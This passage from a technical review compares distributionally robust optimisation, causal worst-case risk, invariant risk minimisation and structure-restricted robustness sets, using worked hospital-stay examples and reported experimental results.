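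If the modeller knows the shift's size $r$ but not its direction, a ball of radius $r$ covers the whole shift. For robust satisficing, Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to the highest loss that the ERM decision could have under a shift of that size. With plenty of data, the two methods have the same robustness penalty, but the bound for robust satisficing is higher by $kr$.

Now suppose the modeller knows the direction and expects a particular distribution $P_t$ at distance $r$. The ball's penalty exceeds that of robust satisficing by at least

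$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{B}(P_S,r)}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\ell(x_S)],$$

apart from sampling error. Here $x_S$ is the best decision for the training distribution $P_S$, and $\mathcal{B}(P_S,r)$ is the ball. This is the over-conservatism argument as a formula: the loss under the worst distribution in the ball, minus the loss under the one that the modeller expects. The gap is zero if the expected shift is also the most damaging one of its size. The same subtraction for ERM in the worked example, with the order-two ball used there, gives $35.6-1.75\approx34$.

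Both results compare upper bounds on loss, and the method with the lower bound may not have the lower actual loss. Li and colleagues therefore simulated a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. Running short costs 3 per unit of the first product and 5 per unit of the second, and each unsold unit costs 1. When the size of the shift was known but its direction was random, DRO had lower losses overall than robust satisficing. It also tended to improve on ERM as the shifts grew. DRO ordered more of the second product, which reduced losses a lot when demand for that product rose and increased them by somewhat less when demand for the first product rose.

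The ball in this simulation contained only normal distributions with the training covariance, so the adversary could choose only the two average demands. Li and colleagues note that, for this type of loss, an unrestricted order-one Wasserstein ball gives the same decision as ERM. The evidence for DRO therefore comes from a neighbourhood that already has a good deal of structure.

In a second simulation, how DRO compared with other methods depended on the cost of advance stock. Ten stores stocked up before demand rose by an amount the modeller had to guess, and emergency orders cost 30 per unit. When advance stock cost 5 per unit and the modeller guessed too high, DRO bought far too much and had a substantially higher total cost than both ERM and robust satisficing. When advance stock cost 20 per unit, DRO bought less and could do better than robust satisficing.

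### Which premises survive

The claim that large balls contain implausible distributions is well supported for both divergences and transport distances. The claim that a ball must be large in every direction holds for unrestricted transport balls with many inputs, but is weaker for divergence balls, whose width depends on the training data. Real shifts run in few directions in some settings, but whether they do in general is an open question.

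The premise about accuracy is not true in general. A ball can produce the ERM model, a better one or a much worse one, depending on the loss, the quality of the data and whether the most damaging shift resembles the real one. In Hu and colleagues' measurements on unshifted data, their structured set usually reduced accuracy more than the ball did. But it protected against the shifts it was built for, which the ball mostly failed to do.

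## When the causal assumptions are incomplete or wrong

A causal shift set depends on what the modeller knows about the mechanisms. Training data often fit several causal models that imply different test distributions. The modeller can partly address this by guarding against every causal model that fits the data. Sometimes the modeller assumes a mechanism is fixed and it changes, which is harder to guard against.

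### Directions that training never shifted

Data *identify* a quantity if only one value of it fits them. Kostin and colleagues prove that in the additive-shift model, $X_e=A_e+\eta$ and $Y_e=\beta^{*\top}X_e+\xi$, the training environments identify the causal coefficients only along directions in which the inputs shifted. The proof compares each environment with a reference environment, numbered 0, that has no shift:

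$$\mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0]=\Sigma_\eta\beta^*+\Sigma_{\eta\xi},\qquad \mathbb{E}[X_eY_e]=\big(\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]+\Sigma_\eta\big)\beta^*+\Sigma_{\eta\xi}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\beta^*$. The modeller can compute both this difference and the matrix $\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]$, which is the rise in the average products of the inputs. Together they determine $\beta^*$ along every direction in which environment $e$ shifted the inputs. The matrix maps any direction perpendicular to all the training shifts to zero, so the data contain no information about the coefficient in that direction.

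When environments differ only in their averages, each one adds at most one direction along which $\beta^*$ is known, so Kostin and colleagues need about as many environments as input variables to know $\beta^*$ fully.

An invented example adds a second input, the number of doses of a drug ($X_2$), to the number of tests ($X_1$). Both are deviations from the first hospital's averages, and their noise terms are uncorrelated with variance 1. At the first hospital, patients stay 1.5 days longer for each extra test or dose. The second hospital orders one more test for every patient but prescribes the drug in the same way.

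As in the worked example with tests alone, comparing the two hospitals gives an effect of one day per test. But the averages of $X_2^2$ and $X_2Y$ are the same at both hospitals. The drug might lengthen stays, or doctors might give more of it to patients who would have stayed longer anyway. Each row below is a causal model that fits both hospitals' averages, variances and covariances exactly:

| Effect of one dose on the stay | Covariance of doses with $\xi$ | Variance of $\xi$ |
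|---|---|---|
| 1 day longer | 0.5 | 1 |
| None | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 day shorter | 2.5 | 7 |

Statisticians call such models *observationally equivalent*. Their predictions differ only for hospitals that prescribe differently. If a hospital gives everybody two more doses, the average stay lengthens by two days under the first model and shortens by two days under the last. Data from more patients at the same two hospitals would not help to choose between the models.

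### A worst case over models and shifts

Anchor regression and DRIG avoid this problem by covering only shifts in directions that the training environments already contain. Kostin and colleagues ask what a modeller can guarantee when the test shift may also go in new directions. They define the *worst-case robust risk* as the highest robust risk under any model that fits the training data:

$$R_{\text{wc}}(\beta)=\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_{\text{eq}}}R_{\text{rob}}(\beta;\theta).$$

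Here $\theta$ denotes the causal coefficients and noise covariances, and $\Theta_{\text{eq}}$ denotes the set of observationally equivalent models. Without a further assumption, this risk can be infinite, because a coefficient that the data don't identify could have any size. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the coefficient vector has length at most $C$, a chosen number.

They split the bound on the test shift into two parts, $M=\gamma M_{\text{seen}}+\gamma'UU^\top$. The matrix $M_{\text{seen}}$ covers directions that the training data contain, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the new ones. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ set the strengths. Theorem 3.1 then gives

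$$R_{\text{wc}}(\beta)=R_0(\beta)+\gamma\,(\beta^{S}-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{S}-\beta)+\gamma'\big(C_{\text{ker}}+\|U^\top\beta\|\big)^2.$$

$R_0(\beta)$ is the ordinary risk in the reference environment. The middle term is the penalty that anchor regression and DRIG also use, which pulls the model towards $\beta^S$, the identified part of the causal coefficients. The last term is the added risk from not knowing the rest, where $C_{\text{ker}}=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta^S\|^2}$ is the greatest length the unidentified part can have.

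The last term is easy to derive in the example. Suppose the model has a coefficient $b_2$ on doses, and a hospital shifts doses by an amount whose mean square is $\gamma'$. Each extra dose changes the stay by $\beta_2^*$ days and the prediction by $b_2$. If we know only that $|\beta_2^*|\le C_{\text{ker}}$, the gap between these changes can be as large as $C_{\text{ker}}+|b_2|$ when they have opposite signs. The only way to reduce this worst-case gap is to bring $b_2$ closer to zero.

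With $C=\sqrt2$ the identified coefficient of 1 on tests leaves $C_{\text{ker}}=1$. If the testing policy stays as it was, the best coefficient on doses is

$$b_2=\frac{1.5-\gamma'}{1+\gamma'}\quad\text{for }\gamma'<1.5,\qquad b_2=0\quad\text{for }\gamma'\ge1.5.$$

With no new shift, the coefficient is 1.5, the same as ERM's, and at $\gamma'=0.5$ it is 0.67. Once $\gamma'$ reaches 1.5, the model stops using doses. Kostin and colleagues call this abstaining, and they prove that it is optimal in general once $\gamma'$ exceeds a threshold. Their formula gives an upper bound on that threshold, which is 3 in this example.

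The theorem also shows that, above the threshold, no linear model, whatever method is used to fit it, can have a worst-case robust risk below $\gamma'C_{\text{ker}}^2$ plus the best robust risk that an abstaining model attains on the known directions. The best attainable risk levels off as known shifts get stronger, but rises without limit as new shifts get stronger.

Anchor regression's causal structure does not help it in the new directions. Kostin and colleagues conclude that when all test shifts are new, its worst-case risk grows at the same rate as pooled ERM's as $\gamma'$ increases. In the example, both leave the coefficient on doses at 1.5, so both risks grow by $(1+1.5)^2=6.25$ per unit of $\gamma'$, compared with 1 for the abstaining model. If the inputs' noise terms were correlated, their formula would allow somewhat different slopes, but both risks would still grow linearly. For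 very small new shifts, though, anchor regression with the right $\gamma$ is close to the best any method can do.

### The price of a valid bound

This answers the objection that causal guarantees fail when the data don't identify the mechanism, because the worst-case robust risk is a valid certificate whichever of the equivalent models is true. The table shows the loss in test accuracy from using this guarantee at a hospital that gives everybody two more doses, so $\gamma'=4$. ERM is the model fitted to the first hospital's data.

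| True effect of one dose | ERM's risk | Abstaining model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day longer | 1.50 | 6.75 |
| None | 9.50 | 2.75 |
| 1 day shorter | 25.50 | 6.75 |

The abstaining model's certificate is 6.75 and ERM's is 25.5. But if a dose does lengthen the stay by a day, abstaining more than quadruples the risk. If prescribing doesn't change, the abstaining model's risk is 2.75 and ERM's is 0.5, because the number of doses helped predict how long a patient would stay.

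In the new directions, the penalty acts much like a Wasserstein ball's, since both shrink coefficients towards zero to guard against shifts of unknown effect. But the ball shrinks every coefficient, including the one on tests, whose effect is identified from the data. The more directions the training environments do not shift, the more the causal method behaves like a neighbourhood method.

The modeller also has to choose $C$, and the training data can't confirm the choice. If a dose actually shortened stays by three days, the abstaining model's risk would be 38.75, far above its certificate of 6.75. Raising $C_{\text{ker}}$ to 3 makes the certificate valid again, at 38.75, but the model then abstains sooner, from $\gamma'=0.5$. The meaning of $C$ also depends on the units of the inputs, because a coefficient per milligram is a thousandth of a coefficient per gram.

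With finite data, the modeller must also decide which directions count as seen. Sampling error makes two hospitals' covariances differ a little in every direction, even those with no real shift. Kostin and colleagues can estimate the seen directions consistently if they know how many there are, or if the real shifts are large enough for a cut-off to separate them from the noise.

Knowing more about the causal structure would shrink the set of equivalent models. Kostin and colleagues contrast their method with partial transportability, a related framework that starts from a known causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which).

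### The gene-expression experiment

Kostin and colleagues tested the theory on single human cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. From 622 genes, they kept the 28 that were always active in cells without an intervention. They then predicted each of the 28 from the three other genes most strongly related to it.

Each problem had three training sets, each containing the 10,691 cells without an intervention and 20 cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three input genes. Each training set therefore had a shift in only one input, as in the example with tests and doses.

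The test sets mixed cells with the same gene suppressed as in training and cells with one of the other two genes suppressed. The second group, the unseen shifts, made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test set. To vary the strength of the shift, the researchers started with the tenth of cells closest to the normal average for the suppressed gene and gradually added more distant ones.

The paper compares five methods: ERM on the pooled data, anchor regression, DRIG, the paper's own worst-case robust predictor, and invariant causal prediction (ICP). ICP looks for sets of inputs that predict the outcome in the same way in every environment and keeps only the inputs that all such sets share. Average squared errors ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

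Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when there were no unseen shifts, but both did worse than ERM once a third of the test cells came from unseen shifts. The worst-case robust predictor did better than the existing methods when unseen shifts were present, and its lead grew with the share of test cells from those shifts. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts got stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose significantly.

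This is good evidence that the ranking depends on which directions the test data shift in, because the researchers controlled that directly. It is weaker evidence about how far anchor regression and DRIG fall behind ERM in practice. Both methods used $\gamma=50$ throughout, and a $\gamma$ closer to 1 would have brought them closer to ERM. They also magnified differences estimated from only 20 shifted cells, so some of their loss may be sampling error. For the worst-case robust predictor, the researchers set $C_{\text{ker}}$ to 1 by hand.

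### Invariant risk minimisation

The methods so far work with given inputs. For images, where the inputs are pixels, a modeller would first have to learn features whose relation to the outcome is stable, which *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) attempts to do. *Invariant Risk Minimization* uses the example of cows, which mostly appear on green pasture in photographs, and camels, which mostly appear in deserts. If the share of cows on grass differs between two countries, that difference is evidence that the background is an unreliable feature.

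IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the inputs, and a predictor $w$ that uses it, such that the same $w$ is the best choice in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_eR_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

A representation that includes the background fails this condition if the best weight on green differs between the countries. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, treats $\Phi$ as the whole predictor and adds a penalty for each environment. The penalty is the squared derivative of that environment's risk with respect to a factor that multiplies all predictions, evaluated at 1. It is zero in every environment if no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the risk in any of them.

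*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many training environments IRM needs. In the paper's model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features have relations that vary. The observed inputs are a function of both kinds. When that function is linear, data are unlimited and the environments are not degenerate, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than $d_e$ training environments.

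Unreliable features can combine into one that looks reliable. Suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. For positive labels, they average 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other, and the signs are reversed for negative labels. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for positive labels in both environments. A predictor that uses the sum satisfies IRM's condition exactly and has a lower training risk than one that ignores it, so IRM selects it. A third environment in which both features average 2 for positive labels would reveal the problem, because the sum would average 4 there and no other combination has the same average in all three environments.

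Rosenfeld and colleagues also show a worse result for IRM with non-linear representations. They construct a predictor that matches the best invariant one on nearly all training examples and incurs almost no penalty. On test environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM, and it can be wrong on more than 97% of cases if the environmental features' relations to the label reverse there. The same construction works against related methods, including REx's variance penalty. This proves that a bad solution exists and that the objective can't exclude it, but not that training a network would arrive at it.

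The practical version of invariant risk minimization has a separate defect. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the squared error.

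| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM uses only shape, but practical IRM relies on colour even more than ERM does, and Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many training environments would not correct this. For squared error, the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fY]$, where $f$ is the prediction. Both sides are linear functions of how often colour matches the label, so a predictor that satisfies the equation at 80% and 75% satisfies it at every other rate, and further environments would not rule it out.

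The failure depends on the match rates. With those of the original Colored MNIST, the practical version of IRM finds the same predictor as exact IRM and does far better than ERM on the reversed colours. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments, although its theorem requires many more.

ICP has similar requirements. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) assumes that no environment changes the outcome's own mechanism and that the noise terms are independent. It then gives two conditions under which the direct causes are the smallest set of inputs with a stable relation to the outcome. The relation must change across environments for every set that leaves out a direct cause, and for every set that includes an effect of the outcome. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

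A hospital bill, for example, is an effect of the length of stay. If all training hospitals charge the same rates, the set containing the direct causes and the bill predicts the stay equally well at each of them and passes the stability test, but its predictions fail at a hospital with different rates. Testing for stability is also difficult with limited data. At a nominal error rate of 5%, two natural test designs that Patel tried rejected truly stable sets 49% and 100% of the time.

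### Interventions on the outcome or its hidden causes

Data from more environments can't correct a model that is wrong about what stays fixed. Kostin and colleagues allow shifts in the inputs but none in the outcome's own mechanism or in the hidden variables. Suppose that, unknown to the modeller, the second hospital in the example also discharges everybody half a day later. The average of $X_1Y$ then rises by 1.5 from the first hospital to the second, while the average of $X_1^2$ still rises by 1, so the modeller concludes that each test adds 1.5 days instead of one.

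The wrong model fits both hospitals perfectly. It implies that the coefficient of 1.5 on tests is causal and that no change in testing policy can raise the risk, so the certificate for such changes is 0.5. At a hospital that orders three more tests and discharges patients at the usual time, the actual risk is 2.75. The worst-case robust risk doesn't help, because the true model isn't among those the modeller considers equivalent.

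Anchor regression and DRIG, the method of Shen and colleagues, allow this kind of intervention. Their guarantee still holds, but for a narrower set of shifts. With these two hospitals, it covers only further shifts in which discharge is delayed by half a day for each extra test. A hospital with three more tests and the usual discharge time is outside the set. Both analyses give the same fitted coefficient, 1.5, and differ only in the stated guarantee.

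IRM falls in between. Its theory allows the variance of the outcome's noise to change within a finite range, because this doesn't change the best prediction. But the average outcome given its direct causes must stay the same, a condition that late discharge violates.

| Method | Direct changes to the outcome or hidden causes | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robust risk | None | Bounded shifts in the inputs, including new directions |
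| Anchor regression | Additive shifts that the anchor produces | Larger shifts in the same joint directions |
| DRIG | Changes in the mean and variance of the noise | Test noise within a bound set by the training environments |
| IRM | Noise variance of the outcome, within a finite range | Changes to other variables, given enough environments |
| ICP | None | The selected inputs are direct causes |

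Kostin and colleagues leave out interventions on the outcome because their method needs the data to identify at least part of the causal coefficients, and such interventions undermine this.

Extra environments can expose some wrong assumptions. If a third hospital ordered one more test and discharged patients at the usual time, we would estimate from its data that a test adds one day, and from the second hospital's data that it adds 1.5. The additive-shift model can't fit both. But if every hospital that orders more tests also discharges patients later in the same proportion, the estimates agree and the extra environments don't reveal the error.

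## Neighbourhoods restricted by known structure

Several methods keep a ball's radius but use partial knowledge to remove implausible distributions from the ball. Depending on the method, the modeller has to supply anything from the names of the variables that can shift to a full set of structural equations. A generative model trained on the data can also replace explicit knowledge.

### Naming the variables that shift

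Suppose a modeller knows that hospitals differ only in the ages of their patients. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, start from a divergence ball and keep only the distributions that an intervention on the named variables $Z$ could produce. This *intersection set* is

$$\{Q:\ Q=\nu(Z)\,P(V\setminus Z\mid Z),\ \ D(\nu(Z)\,\|\,P(Z))\le\delta\},$$

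where $V$ stands for all the variables, including the outcome, and $\nu$ is the new distribution of $Z$. (The grouped set of Hu and colleagues is the case where $Z$ is a category.)

The adversary must give the same weight to all patients of the same age, so only the average loss at each age matters. In the earlier example, four patients had losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the plain ball's worst-case loss was 3.5 when no weight could more than double. If the younger two have losses of 1 and 3 and the older two have losses of 2 and 4, the adversary restricted to the intersection set does the most harm by putting all the weight on the older two, whose average loss is 3.

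Singh and colleagues assume that the modeller has measured all common causes and that no other variable in the model causes $Z$. The worked example with tests violates the first assumption because the model omits severity. Patients with the same number of tests stay one day less at the target hospital than at the first. A change in the distribution of test counts can't produce that difference, so the set excludes the target hospital at every radius.

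In a simulation, Singh and colleagues trained linear models on two groups, then increased the share of the training minority group in the test data. ERM had the lowest error when the shift was small. The plain ball had the highest error of the neighbourhood methods, and the intersection set did well at both small and large shifts. The causal predictor did badly because a linear model could not fit the curved true relationship. The researchers tuned every method separately for each test distribution, which is not possible in practice.

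Their other experiments estimate how well a treatment policy would perform after a shift. One policy sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and is less accurate for patients whose race is not recorded. When the share of these patients grew, the plain ball's estimate of the policy's accuracy had a mean squared error of about 0.7. Ignoring the shift gave an error of about 0.1, and the intersection set had a lower error than both.

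In a simulator of sepsis treatment, a policy scores 1 if the patient leaves intensive care and −1 if the patient dies. Its estimated value was −0.037 without robustness, −0.939 with the plain ball and −0.662 with the intersection set, which let only the behaviour of glucose levels shift. The intersection set is less pessimistic than the plain ball, but Singh and colleagues do not compare these estimates with the policy's value in a shifted environment, so they are not evidence of greater accuracy.

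The radius still matters. In another simulation with a fixed radius, ignoring the shift worked best when the shift was small, the intersection set worked best when it was moderate, and the plain ball worked best when it was very large. Venkatesh and colleagues avoid choosing a radius by pairing a list of plausible input distributions with a list of plausible labelling rules and taking all mixtures of the pairs.

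### Why a ball can become more cautious as the shift grows

Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, use a small linear programme to show the value of knowing the type of shift. A decision-maker sees a number $z$ and then chooses $x$ between −1 and 1. The aim is to minimise the value that $cx$ stays at or below with probability $\alpha$, where $c=z+\varepsilon$. In training, $z$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent normal variables with mean 0. In testing, the mean of $z$ is $s$. The best choice is $x=-1$ if $c$ is very likely to be positive, and $x=1$ if it is very likely to be negative. The cautious choice is $x=0$, which makes $cx$ zero for any $c$.

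Let both variances be 1 and $\alpha=0.8$. The structured method assumes covariate shift, so the mean of $c$ given $z$ is still $z$, and the method chooses 0 only when $z$ is between −0.84 and 0.84.

The ball contains every pair of means for $c$ and $z$ within some distance of zero, with the covariances held fixed. The real shift raises both means by $s$, so the ball needs a radius of $\sqrt2\,s$ to include it. A ball of that radius also includes a shift that raises the mean of $z$ by $s$ and lowers the mean of $c$ by $s$, which makes $c$ lower by $2s$ for any given $z$. To guard against this, the ball method chooses 0 whenever $z$ is between $-(0.84+2s)$ and $0.84+2s$. Typical values of $z$ are close to $s$, well inside that range. These rules imply the following probabilities of the cautious choice:

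| Shift $s$ | Structured method | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 12% | 99.8% |

Cai and colleagues print a formula with a margin of $\sqrt2\,s$ instead of $2s$. Their margin gives 90% and 95% for the ball in the last two rows, but the trend is the same.

The whole difference comes from the assumption of covariate shift. If $c=z-2+\varepsilon$ in testing, the structured method still chooses −1 when $z=1$, and its average cost is 1 instead of the −1 that the assumption implied. The ball method, with a radius large enough to include this shift, would have chosen 0, at a cost of 0.

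With real data, Cai and colleagues predict a range for $c$ and widen it until it covers a share $\alpha$ of held-out training examples. They weight each example by how much more common it is in the test distribution than in training. Under covariate shift, they estimate these weights from unlabelled test inputs, which a ball does not use. Errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. Coverage can miss its target by as much as the total variation distance between the real and estimated test distributions, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

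In a simulation with a coverage target of 80%, coverage without weighting was 55% with four inputs and 42% with eight. When a neural network estimated the weights, coverage was 81% and 83%, respectively.

### Specifying how a mechanism may shift

Intersection sets, as Singh and colleagues solve them, can't describe a change in testing policy, because the decision to order a test depends on the patient. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe such changes with a few parameters. In their example, the probability of a laboratory test $O$ depends on age $A$ and on whether the patient has a disease, $Y$. If $\eta(A,Y)$ is the log-odds of a test in training, the shifted probability is

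$$P_\delta(O=1\mid A,Y)=\sigma\big(\eta(A,Y)+s(Y;\delta)\big),\qquad s(Y;\delta)=\delta_0(1-Y)+\delta_1Y,$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability. The parameter $\delta_0$ changes the testing of healthy patients and $\delta_1$ that of sick ones. The set contains every distribution for which the vector $(\delta_0,\delta_1)$ has length at most $\lambda$, so it is a ball of parameters rather than of distributions.

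In a simpler version without age, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. With $\lambda=2$, either the rate for healthy patients can rise to 73% or the rate for sick patients can fall to 27%, but not both. Thams and colleagues compare this with a method that keeps the disease rate fixed and finds the worst 20% of patients within each disease group. Its worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. So a ball can contain absurd testing policies even when it allows only the right mechanism to change.

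They use their sets to audit trained models, not to train new ones. The audit approximates the loss near the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The gradient $g$ and the matrix $H$ are averages over the training distribution, so the auditor needs no data from a shifted hospital. For a uniform change in testing, $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and $O$ among patients with the same age and disease status. If the model typically does worse on tested patients than on similar untested ones, $g$ is positive and more testing raises the loss. Standard algorithms can use $g$ and $H$ to quickly find the $\delta$ of a given length with the highest approximate loss.

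Thams and colleagues audited a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic photographs of faces. They varied 31 parameters that set how common attributes such as baldness and lipstick are among people with given other attributes. At $\lambda=2$, the worst shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average; they had predicted 86.3%. One of these shifts raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women with lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. It reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. At $\lambda=8$, the average drop was 23 points.

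This kind of audit covers only the changes that the modeller has written down. For example, a new camera would change the photographs without changing anybody's attributes, and the 31 parameters can't represent that. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss is too optimistic when such changes are left out. The worst-case loss is also an approximation that becomes less reliable as $\lambda$ grows.

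### Estimating the range of each coefficient

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, study bandit problems, in which a policy chooses an action for each case and receives a reward. They write each variable that shifts as a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. They fit these equations to several subsets of the training data, let each coefficient vary between its lowest and highest fitted values, and set similar limits on the noise. An optimiser then searches within these limits for the combination with the lowest average reward.

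On synthetic data with rewards between 0 and 1, a KL ball gave a worst-case average reward of −86, and a version with separate radii for inputs and rewards gave −35. The structural method came very close to the real worst case. Reweighting rewards between 0 and 1 can never produce a negative average, so the two negative figures must reflect a failure of the numerical method and not only the size of the balls.

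The comparison on voting records from Michigan cities is more informative. The shifts there were much smaller, and the two balls gave 0.10 and 0.17. The structural method and Thams and colleagues' method both came closer to the real worst case. Avery and colleagues accept that a KL ball may be a good model when shifts are small perturbations of the training data.

The synthetic test suits the structural method because the true equations are linear and the test shifts are no larger than those in training. If a coefficient at a new site falls outside the fitted range, the certificate may fail. Avery and colleagues also repeated the experiments with wrong causal graphs, and on the synthetic data the structural method was still more accurate than every alternative except the same method with the right graph. Some mistakes in the graph do little harm because a coefficient's range can include zero,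 which removes a false causal link. The method of Thams and colleagues overestimated the worst-case reward on the synthetic data, which is more dangerous for a certificate than underestimating it.

### Transport plans that follow the causal equations

Causal knowledge can also restrict a Wasserstein ball. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, assume that the modeller knows or can estimate all the structural equations, and that the noise terms are independent. Their example has two variables, age and education, on standardised scales:

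$$A:=U_A,\qquad E:=\alpha A+U_E.$$

A plain transport plan can move each person's age and education in any way the budget allows. A structural plan converts each person's data into the noise terms $U_A$ and $U_E$, moves each term independently, and converts the results back with the same equations. It can raise everyone's education or make education more variable, but it can't add education only for older people, because $U_E$ would then depend on age, which in practice would change the effect of age on education.

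The figures in this paragraph are an original calculation for $\alpha=1$, with noise variances of 1 and an order-two ball of radius 1, where distance is measured on the noise terms. A model that predicts average education for everyone has a mean squared error of 2. Its worst-case error is 8 over the unrestricted ball and 5.83 over the structural set. In the unrestricted ball, the adversary raises both noise terms for people whose education is already high. These moves depend on the sum of the two terms, which a structural plan does not allow.

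The restriction matters less for training in this example, where the gain in accuracy comes entirely from the choice of distance. Suppose the model predicts education as $bA$. Training with a plain ball of radius 1, with moves measured on age and education themselves, gives $b=0.5$ and raises the ordinary error from 1 to 1.25. Measuring moves on the noise terms instead gives the correct slope of 1, whether or not the plan has to treat the terms separately.

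Ehyaei and colleagues trained no predictive model, so they report no accuracy figures. They compared worst-case losses for age and education under their structural set and under an earlier set that preserves only the causal graph. The earlier set fixes which variables affect which, but allows a weak effect to become a strong one. For the squared difference between age and education, the earlier set's worst-case loss was 5.5% higher than the structural set's at a radius of 0.1 and 29.6% higher at 0.4. For the squared sum, the gap was less than 2% at every radius. They estimated each worst case from 10,000 random distributions, so the figures are approximate.

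The strict rule makes the distance hard to compute. A relaxed version allows any plan but adds a penalty equal to $\varepsilon$ times the KL divergence between the plan and the nearest version of it that moves the noise terms independently. At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and as $\varepsilon$ grows it approaches the structural one. An iterative algorithm can compute the relaxed distance between two given samples. Efficient training would need a dual form for the worst-case loss, which Ehyaei and colleagues do not yet have.

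Known equations also help when the radius only has to cover sampling error. With ten variables and an order-two distance, halving the radius takes 16 times as much data for the structural set and about a thousand times as much for a plain ball.

If the equations change, the certificate no longer applies. In the example, the model with a slope of 1 has a certificate of 4, but its error would be 5 if education fell by one unit per unit of age at the test site instead of rising. Hidden common causes violate the independence assumption. Small errors in estimating the equations matter less, since Ehyaei and colleagues prove that they have only a small effect on the relaxed distance.

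### Learning what plausible data look like

For images or long time series, a modeller may be unable to write down any equations. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use a generative model instead, which is a model that produces new examples resembling its training data. Their main version is a diffusion model, which learns to recover examples from copies with added noise. If $P_\theta$ is the distribution that the generator produces with parameters $\theta$, and $J(\theta,P_0)$ measures how badly it reconstructs the training data $P_0$, the robustness set is

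$$\{P_\theta:\ J(\theta,P_0)\le\epsilon\}.$$

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator learns to produce examples on which the predictor does badly, but it must still be able to reconstruct the training data. In the second, the predictor trains on those examples.

Wen and Yang prove that the bound on $J$ also bounds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_\theta)$, up to terms that do not depend on $\theta$. This reverses the order of the two distributions in an ordinary KL ball, so the set can include kinds of cases absent from the training data, but the generator must give nonzero probability to everything in that data.

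This limit does not ensure that the new cases are plausible. A distribution that puts 90% of its weight on the training distribution and 10% on arbitrary cases has a divergence of at most $-\log0.9\approx0.105$. Plausibility therefore has to come from the generator's design and what it has learned, about which the theorem guarantees nothing.

In the main experiment, Wen and Yang forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per unit of power). They trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 datasets from other years or regions, including Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives mean squared errors.

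| Method | Average over 14 datasets | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Wasserstein ball inside a generator's latent space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| Generative set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The generative set had the lowest error on every dataset, and its average error was 43% below the KL ball's and 52% below the Wasserstein ball's. Part of the gain comes from the generated data alone, since adding such data to ordinary training did slightly better on average than either ball. Both balls beat ERM on all 14 datasets, which is evidence against the claim that balls usually lose accuracy on real shifts. The comparison includes no test data from the training region and period, so it does not show how much accuracy the generative set loses without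 a shift.

The generator may also be unable to produce the shift that occurs. Wen and Yang call a generator *$\Gamma$-expressive* if, for every possible test distribution, some setting of its parameters produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of it. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the budget $\epsilon$ is large enough to include the closest setting, the search can underestimate the true worst-case loss by up to $L\Gamma$, in addition to its numerical error. With $L=2$ and $\Gamma=0.3$, for example, the extra error could reach 0.6.

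The modeller can't measure $\Gamma$ without knowing the possible test distributions. A generator trained on Californian electricity data may reproduce that data almost perfectly but be unable to imitate a grid with a different mix of power stations.

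## Accuracy on real distribution shifts

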